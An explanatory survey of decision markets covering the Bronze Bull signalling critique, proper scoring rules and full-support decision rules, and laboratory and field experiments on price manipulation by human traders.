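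The theorem does not show that decision markets choose badly. Another reader noted that in futarchy the threshold is a price, set in a second market on the alternative. Dynomight extended the proof to a varying threshold. The reader accepted the extension for each market on its own, but argued that a decision maker needs only to rank the options correctly. The two-coin case shows that the ranking can also be wrong, but only with late information. The theorem also assumes that the exchange always cancels bets below the threshold, so it does not cover an organiser who sometimes carries out a losing option.

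### The Bronze Bull

In all these examples, the link between the choice and the circumstances comes from outside the market, such as from a confidential forecast, a coup or a trick coin. In January 2026 a critic argued that traders could create the link themselves, in which case letting the market make the decision would not help.

Suppose someone proposes spending half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square, as a monument to prosperity. Everyone knows that building it would slightly reduce national welfare, but traders also believe that the country builds such things only when times are good. A contract that pays only if the bull is adopted therefore trades high, because adoption would mean that times are good. A contract that pays only if the market rejects the bull trades low, because rejection would mean that the country could not afford it. The market therefore adopts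 the bull, even though building it would reduce welfare.

To put numbers on this, let welfare be W_G in good times and W_B in bad times if nobody builds the Bull, and let the Bull change welfare by τ in either case. Then

E[W | adopted] − E[W | rejected] = (W_G − W_B) × [P(good | adopted) − P(good | rejected)] + τ.

The first term is the signalling value of the decision and the second is the policy's effect. Suppose good and bad times are equally likely, and the market adopts the Bull with probability 0.7 in good times and 0.3 in bad. Good times are worth an extra 0.5, and the Bull has an effect of −0.1. By Bayes' rule, the chance of good times is 0.7 given adoption and 0.3 given rejection. The signalling value is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and adding the effect of −0.1 gives +0.1, so the market recommends the Bull even though it does harm.

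The mirror image is a bailout ahead of a possible recession. If people take its adoption as confirmation that a crash is coming, the signalling value is −0.2, and a bailout that would add 0.1 shows up as −0.1. The critic thinks the bias is worst when traders are unsure about the economy, because that is when a decision can tell them most, and also when a market ought to be most useful. The critic compares such beliefs to what economists call a sunspot equilibrium, in which a groundless belief survives because everyone acts on it. (The critic also suspects the same bias in Ford's internal markets, where traders were too optimistic about weak ideas.)

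The arithmetic is correct, but it takes the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 as given, and in a binding market they have to come from the trading. Suppose that without the Bull, W is 0.8 in good times and 0.3 in bad times, and that the Bull lowers it by 0.1 in both. If traders know by the close that times will be good, the adopted contract is worth 0.7 and the rejected one 0.8. If they know that times will be bad, the contracts are worth 0.2 and 0.3. If they know nothing about the economy, the decision cannot vary with it, and the prices are the averages, 0.45 and 0.55. The rejected contract is worth more in all three cases, so the Bull loses each time.

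This still holds when knowledge is partial, as long as everyone can see the final prices and react to them. The decision follows mechanically from the prices, so it adds no information to them. The assumed link between the Bull and good times would then disappear, and so would the Bull's value as a signal.

The decision can remain linked to the state of the economy if trading stops too soon. Suppose the adopted contract trades at 0.45 and the rejected contract at 0.55, and some traders get bad news about the economy just before the close. The Bull is about to be rejected, so only bets on the rejected contract look likely to stand, and traders sell that contract. As its price falls towards 0.30, it drops below 0.45, and the market now favours building the Bull. With more time, traders would sell the adopted contract down to 0.20 and the Bull would be rejected. If the market closes first, the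 country builds the Bull at the start of a recession. Averaging prices over two weeks, as in the rule Hanson sketched for national laws, reduces the effect of last-minute trading but also counts prices from before the news.

A superstition can also survive because nobody tests it. Suppose everyone is sure that the Bull will go ahead and believes that only a disaster could stop it. The adopted contract trades at 0.45 and the rejected one at 0.30. The market adopts the Bull, the exchange cancels every trade in the rejected branch, and nobody loses money by holding the belief. A sceptic who buys a few rejected contracts gets a refund. To profit, the sceptic has to buy enough of them to lift their price above 0.45. The market then rejects the Bull, welfare averages 0.55 and the contracts pay off. So Soares's deciding trader can correct the price, but only with enough money to outbid everyone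 who holds the belief.

The critic's case is strongest here, and a point Bailey made in reply to a reader supports it. Someone who knows only that one option is better than another cannot make any set of trades that is sure to profit, since either option may be taken and either may turn out well or badly. A trader who knows that the Bull makes the outcome 0.1 worse, but not how the economy will do, has to risk a swing of 0.5 to profit from that knowledge.

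## What mathematics says about paying traders to be honest

A price can mislead a council even when every trader bids exactly what a contract is worth. Some traders also have a reason to misstate their beliefs, because their bets help determine which option the council takes, and so which bets count. Since 2010, computer scientists have worked out when traders in a decision market can profit from lying and what it would cost to stop them.

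### Scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that sets a forecaster's pay based on the forecast and the outcome. A badly designed formula can reward exaggeration. Suppose a sponsor asks for the chance p that a project will succeed, and pays p dollars if it does and 1 − p dollars if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance is 0.80 expects 68 cents from saying so (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but 80 cents from claiming that success is certain.

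The logarithmic rule removes this temptation. It pays ln p units if the project succeeds and ln(1 − p) units if it fails, where ln is the natural logarithm and the sponsor decides what a unit is worth. (Both numbers are negative, so the sponsor would normally add a fixed fee.) The same forecaster now expects −0.500 units from reporting 0.80, −0.526 from reporting 0.70 and −0.545 from reporting 0.90. Someone who believes the chance is q expects q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is highest only at p = q. This makes the rule strictly proper, meaning that forecasters expect to earn the most only by reporting exactly what they believe. A flat fee of $5 is proper but not strictly proper, because it pays the same whatever the forecaster reports.

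Hanson turned scoring rules into markets. Anyone may change the market's current forecast, and each trader receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. Moving the forecast from p to r therefore pays ln(r/p) if the project succeeds and ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it fails. The trader cannot affect the old forecast's score, so on any single trade they still expect to earn the most by reporting honestly. Someone who plans to trade again may gain by misleading the others first and correcting them later. Successive payments partly cancel, so the sponsor owes only the final forecast's score minus the opening forecast's score. If the market opens at 0.50, that is at most ln 2, or about 0.69 units, however many people trade. An automated market maker, a formula that always quotes a price, can offer the same terms through ordinary contracts.

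### When the forecast picks the option

Suppose the sponsor runs one such market for each of two projects, A and B, then chooses the project with the higher closing price and cancels the other market. The current prices put A's chance of success at 0.79 and B's at 0.20. The last trader, Ben, knows that the true chances are 0.80 and 0.50.

If Ben reports both numbers honestly, the sponsor takes A and pays him only for his correction to A. He expects

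0.80 × ln(0.80/0.79) + 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.21) ≈ 0.0003 units.

His news about B is a much bigger correction, but it earns nothing because the sponsor will never try B. Ben does better to raise B to 0.50, which is honest, and push A down to 0.49, which is not. The sponsor then takes B, and Ben expects

0.50 × ln(0.50/0.20) + 0.50 × ln(0.50/0.80) ≈ 0.22 units.

If a unit is $1,000, an honest report is worth about 30 cents to him and a false one about $223. He loses nothing on his false report about A because the exchange cancels that market. The sponsor's chance of success falls from 0.80 to 0.50.

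Competition gives some protection. If another trader knows the truth about A and can trade after Ben, that trader can restore A to 0.80 and expect to gain about 0.20 units at Ben's expense. Ben's lie works only if he trades last or nobody else knows the truth about A.

Competition helps less in an example from Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*. A company is choosing between solar and wind power. Market prices imply a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind, but an expert knows that solar's chance is 1/3. If the expert reports only this, the company chooses wind, cancels the solar market and pays the expert nothing. By also claiming that wind has no chance of profit, the expert can correct the solar price, keep it above wind's and expect to earn 2/9 of a unit under the quadratic rule, another strictly proper formula.

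The expert can earn an expected 0.21 units even without lying about wind, by lowering solar to 0.41, just above wind's 0.40. A second expert who knows the same facts has no reason to push solar below wind, because that would cancel the bet. The company therefore chooses solar, although everyone who has looked into it knows wind is better. Dynomight's traders stayed out of overpriced markets for much the same reason.

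Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm were the first to analyse these incentives formally, in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). They proved that if a decision market's sponsor always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule can make honesty the best strategy for every trader. But they also showed that if a sponsor consults one expert about options that can only succeed or fail, a suitable payment formula can make the expert reveal which option is best and how likely it is to succeed, though the expert may still say anything about the others.

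### Giving every option a chance

In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), Chen, Kash and colleagues extended the negative result from rules that always take the best-looking option to any rule that sometimes gives an option no chance of being chosen. They proved that a decision market can be strictly proper if and only if the decision rule has full support, meaning that every option has some chance of being chosen whatever the final prices.

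Rewarding honest reports requires full support, meaning that the sponsor gives every option some chance of being chosen. If two traders disagree only about an option that the sponsor is certain not to take, the same report will be most profitable for both, and it cannot be honest for both. Dynomight's proof about cancelled bets rests on the same reasoning. If the sponsor sometimes takes the losing option, traders can be paid for being right about it.

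A small chance is enough if the sponsor divides each payment by the chance of taking that option. An option with a 1 per cent chance produces a payment one time in a hundred, and the payment is a hundred times as large. On average the two factors cancel:

chance of taking the option × (score ÷ chance of taking the option) = score.

A trader's expected income is then the sum of the expected scores for all the options, as if each were an ordinary prediction market certain to pay out, so traders no longer gain by steering the decision. Chen and colleagues compare the sponsor to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare evenly if any question might be marked and those less likely to be marked carry proportionally more weight.

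In Ben's case, suppose the sponsor chooses the leading project 99 per cent of the time and the other one 1 per cent of the time.

| Ben's report | Leading project | Expected pay if the losing market is cancelled | Expected pay if payments are divided by the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.80, B 0.50 (honest) | A | 0.0003 | 0.223 |
| A 0.49, B 0.50 (lie) | B | 0.223 | 0.019 |

The lie now costs Ben about 0.20 units, because the sponsor might still take A and would then multiply his loss by a hundred.

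The individual payments can be very large, however. If Ben is honest and the draw selects B, he receives 91.6 units if B succeeds and owes 47 if it fails. Each of these outcomes happens one time in 200. In the other 99 per cent of cases, he gains or loses no more than a twentieth of a unit. At $1,000 a unit, he could win $91,600 or lose $47,000, for an average return of $223. The theorem assumes that traders care only about the average. Many real traders would decline the bet or want to be paid for the risk.

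The sponsor has the same problem on a larger scale. A market that could cost at most $693 before dividing by the option's chance could cost $69,300 if that chance is 1 per cent, and the maximum cost grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. A budget therefore sets a minimum chance. If an option's price has moved from 0.50 to 0.80 or to 0.20, the most the sponsor could owe before dividing is $470, so a sponsor with a $10,000 budget must give that option a chance of at least 4.7 per cent. Nine losing options whose prices had moved that far would need a combined chance of 42 per cent.

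*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) turns this scheme into contracts that people can buy. When the sponsor has a 1 per cent chance of taking B, a contract on B's success pays $100 if the sponsor takes B and it succeeds, and otherwise nothing. Ben thinks it is worth 50 cents (0.01 × 0.50 × $100). He pays the price up front and gets no refund if the sponsor takes A, so his payment covers the most he can lose and nobody has to collect $47,000 from him later. The expected profit is the same as under the scoring rule, but the gains and losses are distributed differently. Buyers of B contracts would lose their whole stake 199 times out of 200, and they wouldn't know the exact payout when they bought, because the sponsor sets the odds after seeing the final prices. The sponsor still has to pay $100 for each winning contract. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets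 with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that would pass this risk to a third party.

Dividing by the chance also removes decision selection bias if the sponsor decides by a lottery with known probabilities. Suppose the council in the congestion-charge example ran a lottery using its probabilities of adoption, 0.8 in a weak economy and 0.2 in a strong one, and each contract paid W divided by the probability of the option drawn. The adopted contract would be worth 0.5 × 0.8 × (0.54/0.8) + 0.5 × 0.2 × (0.74/0.2) = 0.64, and the rejected contract would be worth 0.60 by the same method. The difference, 0.04, is the charge's true effect. Statisticians use the same weighting to estimate a treatment's effect when some patients were more likely than others to receive it.

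Honest incentives still do not guarantee that the final price will combine everything traders know. Chen and colleagues show that existing proofs for prediction markets carry over when each trader's information about one option is unrelated to the other options. They leave open the case where the information is related, which must be common. For example, a trader who knows that a city's drivers resist changing their habits knows something about how every transport policy would work there.

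### Paying for advice instead of forecasts

For a sponsor who dislikes lotteries, the simplest alternative in the 2014 paper is to offer one expert a percentage of the profit and ask which option to take. The expert's interests then match the sponsor's, so the sponsor can follow the advice every time. This works for any sponsor who wants the highest expected value, but the sponsor gets no forecasts for the rejected options and cannot combine the knowledge of several people.

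In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer asked how much more such an expert can be paid to reveal when the sponsor always follows the recommendation and also wants an honest forecast of its results. They proved that a payment formula can reward honesty about the recommended option's expected value, but not about other features of its results, such as how much they might vary. Rewarding honesty about those features would lead the expert to favour options that are easy to predict. Suppose the best option has ten equally likely outcomes, while a bad one is certain to fail. An expert paid by the quadratic rule expects a score of 0.1 for recommending the best option and 1 for recommending the bad one.

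They also showed that every formula that works amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the sponsor's project. Suppose each share pays $1 if the project succeeds, and the sponsor sells the first for 1 cent, the second for 2 cents and so on up to $1. If the expert recommends A, with its 0.80 chance, they will buy 80 shares. These cost $32.40 and pay $64 on average, for an expected profit of $31.60. If the expert recommends B, they will buy 50 shares and expect a profit of $12.25. The expert therefore recommends A, and the sponsor can infer from the number of shares bought that A's chance is 0.80.

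This result restricts markets with several experts. Unless the others have already settled the decision, no expert may profit when the project goes badly, so the sponsor has to ban short-selling. That would rule out Ana's bet against W in the rejected branch of the congestion-charge market. The sponsor also can't pay experts according to how far they move the forecast, which is how an ordinary prediction market avoids paying for useless information. An expert whose knowledge makes no difference still earns something from holding shares. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest deciding in advance how many shares each expert gets, based on how much the sponsor would pay to learn what that expert knows. But this requires the sponsor to know which experts are useful, which an open market is supposed to reveal.

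### Scoring traders against a proxy

Another way to avoid lotteries is to settle the bets on something the decision can't affect. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) describes a market in which the sponsor has private evidence about the options, such as an early test of a product, and traders forecast what that evidence shows. They are paid as soon as the sponsor reveals it. Since their pay doesn't depend on which option the sponsor takes, the sponsor can always take the best one.

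The price is then a forecast of the sponsor's evidence, and the sponsor has to convert it into a forecast of success. Suppose success and failure are equally likely at first, and each person's evidence points the right way two times out of three. A trader with favourable evidence should put the chance of success at 2/3, but the chance that the sponsor's evidence is also favourable at 5/9 (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3).

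Two variants are designed for a sponsor who has no evidence. In one, an adviser supplies it in return for a share of the profit. In the other, two people supply it and the sponsor pays them for agreeing with each other. The sponsor corrects the payment based on earlier tasks so that they can't profit by always giving the same answer. Both variants fail if the people supplying the evidence collude with the traders. Wang and Pfeiffer tested the basic version only in a simulation. Over about five million rounds, three software agents learned to give forecasts that led to decisions as good as those of a model with access to all the evidence.

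The main drawback of this design is that it pays traders to predict what the sponsor's evidence shows rather than what happens. If that evidence is wrong in a predictable way, traders will predict the mistake. Someone who knows a fact that the evidence doesn't reflect has no reason to reveal it.

### Experts with a stake in the decision

These schemes all assume that traders care only about their trading profits. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* considers an expert who also cares what the sponsor decides. Suppose a company asks the head of a division how likely it is that demand for a new product will be high, and will develop the product if her answer is at least 0.60. She believes the probability is 0.55, but her division would gain from the project. Under the logarithmic rule at $1,000 a unit, raising her answer to 0.60 lowers her expected payoff by only about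 $5, so she will do it if the project is worth more than that to her.

Boutilier proposes subtracting the expert's private benefit from her payment. If the project is worth $20,000 to her and goes ahead, the company deducts $20,000 from her payment, so she has no reason to favour it. To get her to take part, the company may first have to promise her as much as she could gain from her favourite decision.

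The company has to know what the decision is worth to her, though a rough estimate helps. If it knows each of her possible benefits to within $1,000, she can gain at most $2,000 by lying, or $1,000 if the company always uses the same point in the range, such as the middle. A payment formula that penalizes errors severely near the threshold also limits how far she will distort her answer. The company then loses little, because it is almost indifferent between its two choices near the threshold.

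The sponsor of an open market usually doesn't know what its traders stand to gain, especially if they are anonymous. Boutilier also found that the scheme is hard to extend to several experts in turn, since each may expect the next one to change the decision. His model avoids the problem of untested options altogether: demand for the product is the same whatever the company decides. (Whether people with a stake succeed in moving prices in practice is a question for experiments.)

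### Randomisation as policy

Taking a worse option now and then does little harm on average. If the sponsor takes B instead of A 1 per cent of the time, the overall chance of success falls from 0.80 to 0.797. But the sponsor must be willing to take every option. In Soares's market on cancer treatments, a 1 per cent lottery would mean amputating the left leg of about one in a hundred patients who didn't need it.

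A lottery would also change what people propose. If every proposal had a 1 per cent chance of adoption regardless of its price, Hanson's sample fee of $100,000 would be worth paying for any policy worth more than $10 million to its backer. Hanson has said that adopting policies at random could be very expensive, and has suggested only rejecting them at random. That would avoid the worst accidents, but it fails the full-support test because a policy that the market was about to reject would have no chance of adoption, so nobody would have a reason to be honest about its merits.

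The sponsor must also act on the result of the draw. Chen and colleagues give the example of a manager who has to risk hiring the slower of two software developers, and call this "simply not credible behavior". If traders doubt that the sponsor will follow through, the incentive to lie returns. Suppose they think that when the draw selects the trailing project, the sponsor is only 50% likely to accept it and will otherwise switch to the leader. Ben then expects to earn about 0.11 units from honesty and 0.12 from his lie. A public draw that binds the sponsor would help, but an elected government would have a hard time explaining why it carried out a policy that its own market had forecast to be worse.

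*Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (Monroe and Waggoner, 2024) makes the lottery part of a vote. Participants first forecast how each project would affect outsiders. They then buy votes for the projects, at a cost that rises with the square of the number bought, and a draw weighted by the votes selects one project. Every project has some chance of being selected, so the organiser can divide the forecasters' payments by that chance. With two projects, the expected result approaches the best possible one as each participant's stake becomes small compared with the total benefit. People may more readily accept a lottery whose odds reflect their votes than one that exists only to keep traders honest.

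Some proposals for randomising leave out the division, and without it a small lottery achieves very little. The critic who devised the Bronze Bull considered a market that makes 95 per cent of decisions and leaves the other 5 per cent to a coin flip, with ordinary refunds. In the earlier example, the coin flips change the chances of adopting the Bull from 0.7 in good times and 0.3 in bad times to 0.69 and 0.31. The harmful Bull still appears to raise welfare, by 0.09 instead of 0.10. Half of all decisions would have to be coin flips before the Bull stopped looking attractive.

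The critic went too far in concluding that no payment scheme can both reward traders for knowing a policy's effect and let anyone act on what they know. If the contracts on each option paid out in inverse proportion to its chance of being chosen, the Bull's apparent effect would be −0.1 even if a coin flip made the decision only 5 per cent of the time. The trailing option would then have a 2.5 per cent chance, so its contracts would pay forty times the usual amount.

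The alternative is to randomise settlement. In a randomly chosen share of cases, say 1 per cent, the bets stand and the decision maker flips a coin to pick the policy. In the other 99 per cent, the exchange refunds everyone, and the decision maker looks at the prices and decides freely. Because bets count only when a coin picks the policy, traders can't infer anything about the economy from the choice, so the prices should reflect each policy's effect.

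But the bets hardly ever count, which makes it cheap to hold up a false price. The critic imagined two firms competing for a government contract worth V. The worse firm has more money, and officials choose the firm with the higher price 80 per cent of the time. If the worse firm keeps its own price higher, it wins the contract through the officials' choice with probability 0.99 × 0.8, or 0.792. It loses its trading stake only if the market settles and the coin picks that firm, which has a probability of 0.005. It breaks even when

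0.792 × V = 0.005 × stake,

so it could rationally commit a stake of about 158 times the value of the contract. This is somewhat too high, because the firm would win 20 per cent of the officials' choices even with the lower price. Counting only the extra wins gives about 119 times, and interest on the money would reduce it further. Even so, few contracts are so small that a rival could match such a sum.

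Outsiders have little reason to fight back. Suppose bets stay locked up for a month and interest rates are 4 per cent a year. A trader loses a third of a cent in interest on each dollar bet, and the bet counts only one time in 200. When it does count, it has to gain about 67 cents on the dollar to make up for the lost interest.

A reader of the critic's post suggested letting people trade without locking up their money. The critic took this to mean trading on credit, and objected that traders who could default would have nothing at risk. The reader then proposed "lottery collateral", in which a provider sells claims that pay $1 only if the random draw makes the bets count. If the chance of that is 0.5 per cent, a $1 claim should cost about half a cent, and a trader can use it to back a $1 bet. The trader cannot default, because they have paid for the claim in advance and it pays out whenever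 the bets count. At the same interest rate, a bet would now be worth making for a gain of a third of a cent on the dollar.

This is another way of dividing by the chance, since one dollar of the trader's money backs $200 of bets. The favoured firm can buy the same claims, but it would now trade against everyone who notices that its price is too high. Somebody must still be able to pay out $200 if the draw comes up, for each dollar received. The reader suggests spreading the claims over many markets whose draws seldom coincide, which could work for an agency that awards thousands of contracts a year. A country deciding whether to change its monetary system has only one draw, so a provider would have to hold nearly the full amount in reserve.

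## Laboratory and field experiments on manipulation

A firm that wants a government contract, or a lobby that wants a bill to fail, may accept trading losses if its trades move a price that officials are watching. Economists have tested whether such manipulation works by paying volunteers to distort prices in laboratory markets and by placing arbitrary bets in real ones. Most of these experiments used ordinary prediction markets, where every bet settles, so the results apply only partly to decision markets.

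### Manipulators who failed

In 2006 Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter published an experiment in which volunteers traded an asset that would pay one of three amounts. The experimenters told half the traders one of the two amounts it would not pay, and told the other half the second. Together the traders had enough information to work out the true value, though no individual did. Some traders, the manipulators, earned a bonus that rose with the median trading price. According to *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011), the manipulation was ineffective because the other traders knew which way the manipulators wanted to push the price and allowed for it.

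In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues added observers who relied on the market price. Each trader received a clue, correct two times out of three, about whether an asset was worth 0 or 100. The observers received no clues, but watched the trading and earned money if they guessed the value correctly. Manipulators earned a bonus for each observer who guessed a target value, which the experimenters chose without regard to the truth. The manipulators tried to move prices, but the observers' guesses were as accurate as they were without manipulators.

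The manipulators in both experiments were fairly weak. They bore their own trading losses, and since several of them wanted the same result, each was better off letting the others pay for it.

### Why a manipulator might improve the price

Hanson thinks that manipulators can make prices more accurate. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea 2009) models a manipulator who wants the price to be near a target that the other traders don't know exactly. If traders know that a lobby generally wants a high price, they subtract the push they expect. The remaining push is unpredictable and unrelated to the asset's value, so the manipulator is in effect a noise trader, someone whose trades carry no information. Informed traders make their money from noise traders, so more noise makes it more profitable to become informed. Hanson concludes in *Rah Price Manipulators*, on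 Overcoming Bias, that an open real-money market should become more accurate when rich and powerful people are known to want to manipulate it.

The model adapts one by the economist Albert Kyle, and a simple version of Kyle's model shows how the argument works. Suppose n traders know what an asset is worth and everyone else's orders are random. Each informed trader expects a profit proportional to

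s / (√n × (n + 1)),

where s is the standard deviation of the random orders. The price leaves 1/(n + 1) of the original uncertainty, measured as variance, unresolved.

If it costs $1,000 to find out the asset's value, and each of the n people who do so can expect to make $10,000 / (√n × (n + 1)) before that cost, four people will do the research. Each of them just breaks even, and a fifth of the uncertainty about the value remains. If a manipulator triples the noise, the $10,000 becomes $30,000, so nine people can break even and only a tenth of the uncertainty remains.

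Manipulation can improve a market's accuracy only if informed traders have enough money and are willing to risk it. Hanson and Oprea (2004), in *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy*, assumed that traders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average profit. If the original four traders could not increase their bets and nobody joined them, tripling the noise would leave 9/13 (about 69 per cent) of the uncertainty. The same manipulator can therefore halve the remaining uncertainty or more than triple it, depending on how much new money comes in.

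Hanson says laboratory experiments have confirmed the prediction that manipulators cannot hurt accuracy. But the experimenters gave traders their information and fixed the number of traders in advance, so nobody could respond to a manipulator by doing research. The experiments are evidence that weak manipulators do little harm, but they did not test whether manipulators attract informed traders.

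### A manipulator with a third of the money

Deck, Lin and Porter designed their experiment to favor the manipulator. Eight other traders each had 300 units of laboratory currency and a clue that was correct two times out of three. The manipulator knew the true outcome and had 1,200 units, a third of all the cash in the market. Forecasters watched the trading and divided 100 units between the two possible outcomes. The manipulator could not keep trading profits and was paid only according to how much the forecasters put on the wrong outcome, earning $6.25 for a round in which they put half their units there and $12.50 if they put all of them there. Deck and colleagues compare the manipulator to a terrorist who wants the security forces to guard the wrong target.

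In the session with manipulators, everyone knew that one might be active in any round, and one was active in 16 of the 20. The correlation between average prices and the best estimate possible from all eight clues was 0.02, where 1 would be a perfect match. It was 0.69 in a session without manipulators, and 0.59 in another that had no manipulators but as much cash as the manipulated market. Inexperienced forecasters in the manipulated market did worse than they would have by guessing, with a correlation of −0.51 between their investments and the truth.

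The manipulators mostly hid the truth by keeping prices near 50. Average prices were about 8 points away from 50 when a manipulator was active and about 16 points away otherwise. Manipulators also made a trading profit in almost 70 per cent of their rounds, while the other traders lost an average of 9 per cent of their money. This is a problem for Hanson's argument, in which the manipulator's losses pay for everyone else's research. However, these manipulators knew the answer, and a lobby that didn't would be more likely to lose money.

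The market still contained some information. Manipulators took part in 57 per cent of trades but posted only 22 per cent of the offers to buy or sell, so the balance of unfilled offers still indicated the truth. The most successful forecasters watched that balance and largely ignored prices. A manipulator who knew this could post misleading offers too.

The experiment had only one session for each condition. The same eight people traded in all 16 manipulated rounds, so the habits of one group could explain much of the result. They were also new to the game, whereas the experimenters chose manipulators who had traded before. The session shows that a rich and determined manipulator can ruin a small market, but it doesn't show how often this would happen.

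### When officials suspect the price

A market price helps decision makers only if they are willing to rely on it. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, ran 14 sessions at the University of Exeter, each with eight traders, four "managers" and 14 rounds. In each round, one of three possible states was true, and each state had an asset that paid out only if that state was true. As in the 2006 experiment, each half of the traders could rule out one false state.

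The experiment used three assets because markets in a single asset often fail to combine traders' information, even without manipulators. If the markets in earlier experiments also had this problem, there was less accuracy to destroy, and the manipulators' failure is less reassuring.

After trading, the managers saw the prices and voted for one of three policies or for the status quo. The policy that matched the true state paid each manager 400 units, either of the others cost them 400, and the status quo paid 100. Backing a policy therefore had a higher expected payoff than the status quo only if the policy had more than a 62.5 per cent chance of being right. In some rounds, two of the eight traders stood to gain 1,000 units if the managers adopted a particular wrong policy. In half the sessions, everyone knew whether a round had manipulators. In the other half, managers and ordinary traders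 knew only that there was a 50 per cent chance of it.

| Condition | Highest price was on the true state | Votes that followed the highest price | Right policy adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulators, and everyone knew it | 93% | 89% | 93% |
| No manipulators, but people were unsure | 95% | 76% | 76% |
| Manipulators, and everyone knew it | 75% | 59% | 59% |
| Manipulators, but others were unsure | 68% | 58% | 43% |

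Suspicion was costly even when it was unfounded. In the rounds where people were unsure but there were no manipulators, a manager who always backed the highest-priced policy would have averaged 374 units. The managers' actual votes were worth 237. The share of votes for the status quo was 13 per cent, compared with 2 per cent when everyone knew the market was clean. (The fall in votes for the right policy, from 88 to 71 per cent, was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.)

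In markets with manipulators, the highest price was still worth following on average, but the managers' votes earned them less than the 100 units they could have had by ignoring the market. Many voted against the highest price, and between a fifth and a quarter of votes went to the policy the manipulators wanted. The managers could have learned more from the gaps between prices. In the 28 manipulated markets where the highest price was at least four times the next highest, it was on the true state 25 times.

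Officials who distrust a market need a better alternative. Choo and colleagues cite an experiment by Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu in which some participants had a reason to mislead the others. Markets combined information better than group discussions did, but participants and outside observers trusted the groups more.

### When the exchange refunds the losing bets

In all these experiments, the bets were settled regardless of what the observers or managers decided. Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, tested what happens when the exchange cancels bets on the rejected option. Online workers traded on two urns. Each urn held 100 balls, either 32 or 68 of them black, and the traders knew which. In the main version, a computer drew a ball from the urn with the higher closing price, paid out on the ball's colour and cancelled the other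 urn's market.

The workers didn't care which urn the computer chose, so any temptation to lie came from the refunds. Like Ben, a worker could sometimes earn more by pushing the better urn's price below the worse urn's, then correcting the worse urn's price. The starting prices made this profitable in about half the rounds. Across the experiment, manipulation paid about five times as much as honesty. A quiz had excluded nearly half the applicants for not understanding the rules, and the trading screen displayed the expected payout in each market.

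In the first experiment, each of 398 workers traded alone with an automated market maker. Manipulation did distort prices, but ordinary mistakes were a bigger problem. Pricing errors for the two urns added up to more than 30 points in a comparison group where the computer drew from both urns, and to about 6 points more than that in rounds where lying paid. Across all rounds, the worse urn had the higher final price 22 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent in the comparison group.

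In the second experiment, 186 workers traded in pairs, and Teschner and colleagues concluded that the presence of another trader eliminated manipulation. Their data are too noisy to establish this, though a second trader probably does make manipulation riskier. They estimated that conditional markets changed the total error by −0.6 points, with a standard error of 5. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −10 to +9, which includes the 6-point effect from the first experiment.

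The first experiment also included a lottery in which a higher price improved an urn's chance of being chosen but did not guarantee it. The lottery didn't reduce manipulation, and the computer picked the worse urn 40 per cent of the time. Teschner and colleagues therefore favour taking the option with the higher price. That advice is sensible if the alternative is their lottery, but the experiment is not a fair test of the theorem about giving every option a chance. The workers did not know the exact risk, and the paper does not describe dividing payments by each urn's chance of selection, which is what makes honesty profitable.

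The paper also gives a real example of traders exploiting a deadline. The American Civics Exchange, a market in political outcomes, awarded cash prizes based on prices at a monthly freeze. In the first month, traders moved prices just before the deadline, when nobody had time to respond. The exchange then switched to a random closing time.

### Random bets in live markets

Early field experiments suggested that real markets recover quickly from manipulation. In experiments reported in 1998, Colin Camerer placed bets at racetracks and then cancelled them. Their effect on the odds seems to have vanished within about twenty minutes. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf made 15 bets in two related Iowa markets on the 2000 presidential election. From these and a century of records, they concluded that prices quickly returned close to their previous levels after attempts at manipulation. But 15 bets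 are too few to detect a small effect that lasts for weeks.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, studied 817 markets on Manifold, the play-money exchange that hosted the trick-coin market. They randomly assigned each market to one of three groups. They bought enough "yes" shares to raise the price by 5 percentage points in the first group, bought enough "no" shares to lower it by 5 points in the second, and did nothing in the third. Random assignment prevented news from systematically favouring one group.

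The bets created a 10-point gap between the "yes" and "no" groups. The gap was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after thirty days and 5.6 after sixty, by which time other traders had undone less than half of the manipulation.

These markets were small, with an average of 27 traders at the time of the bet, and Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any that would have cost more than $2 in play money to move. Traders had little incentive to correct the prices, since someone who spent $2 to move a price from 55 per cent back to a true value of 50 would expect to gain about 10 cents.

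Rasooly and Rozzi then repeated the experiment in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency convertible into dollars. They moved each price by 4 points, at an average cost of about $16. Prices again recovered only partly during the following week. Among markets with recent trading, the recovery was 43 per cent, compared with 51 per cent in similar play-money markets. Real money alone did not make prices recover fully, though these markets were also small. The experiment was too small to measure the difference between real-money and play-money markets precisely.

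Prices recovered faster in markets with more traders. In the main experiment, markets with at least the median number of traders undid 33 per cent of the push in a week, and the others undid 17 per cent. The recovery was 47 per cent for questions that also appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, and 23 per cent for the rest. These comparisons are less reliable because Rasooly and Rozzi could not assign traders or questions at random. But they fit the explanation that people who have no other estimate treat the price as evidence. In a simulation of eleven traders with widely differing beliefs, prices recovered by about 40 per cent. When the simulated traders adopted the market price as their own belief, prices did not recover.

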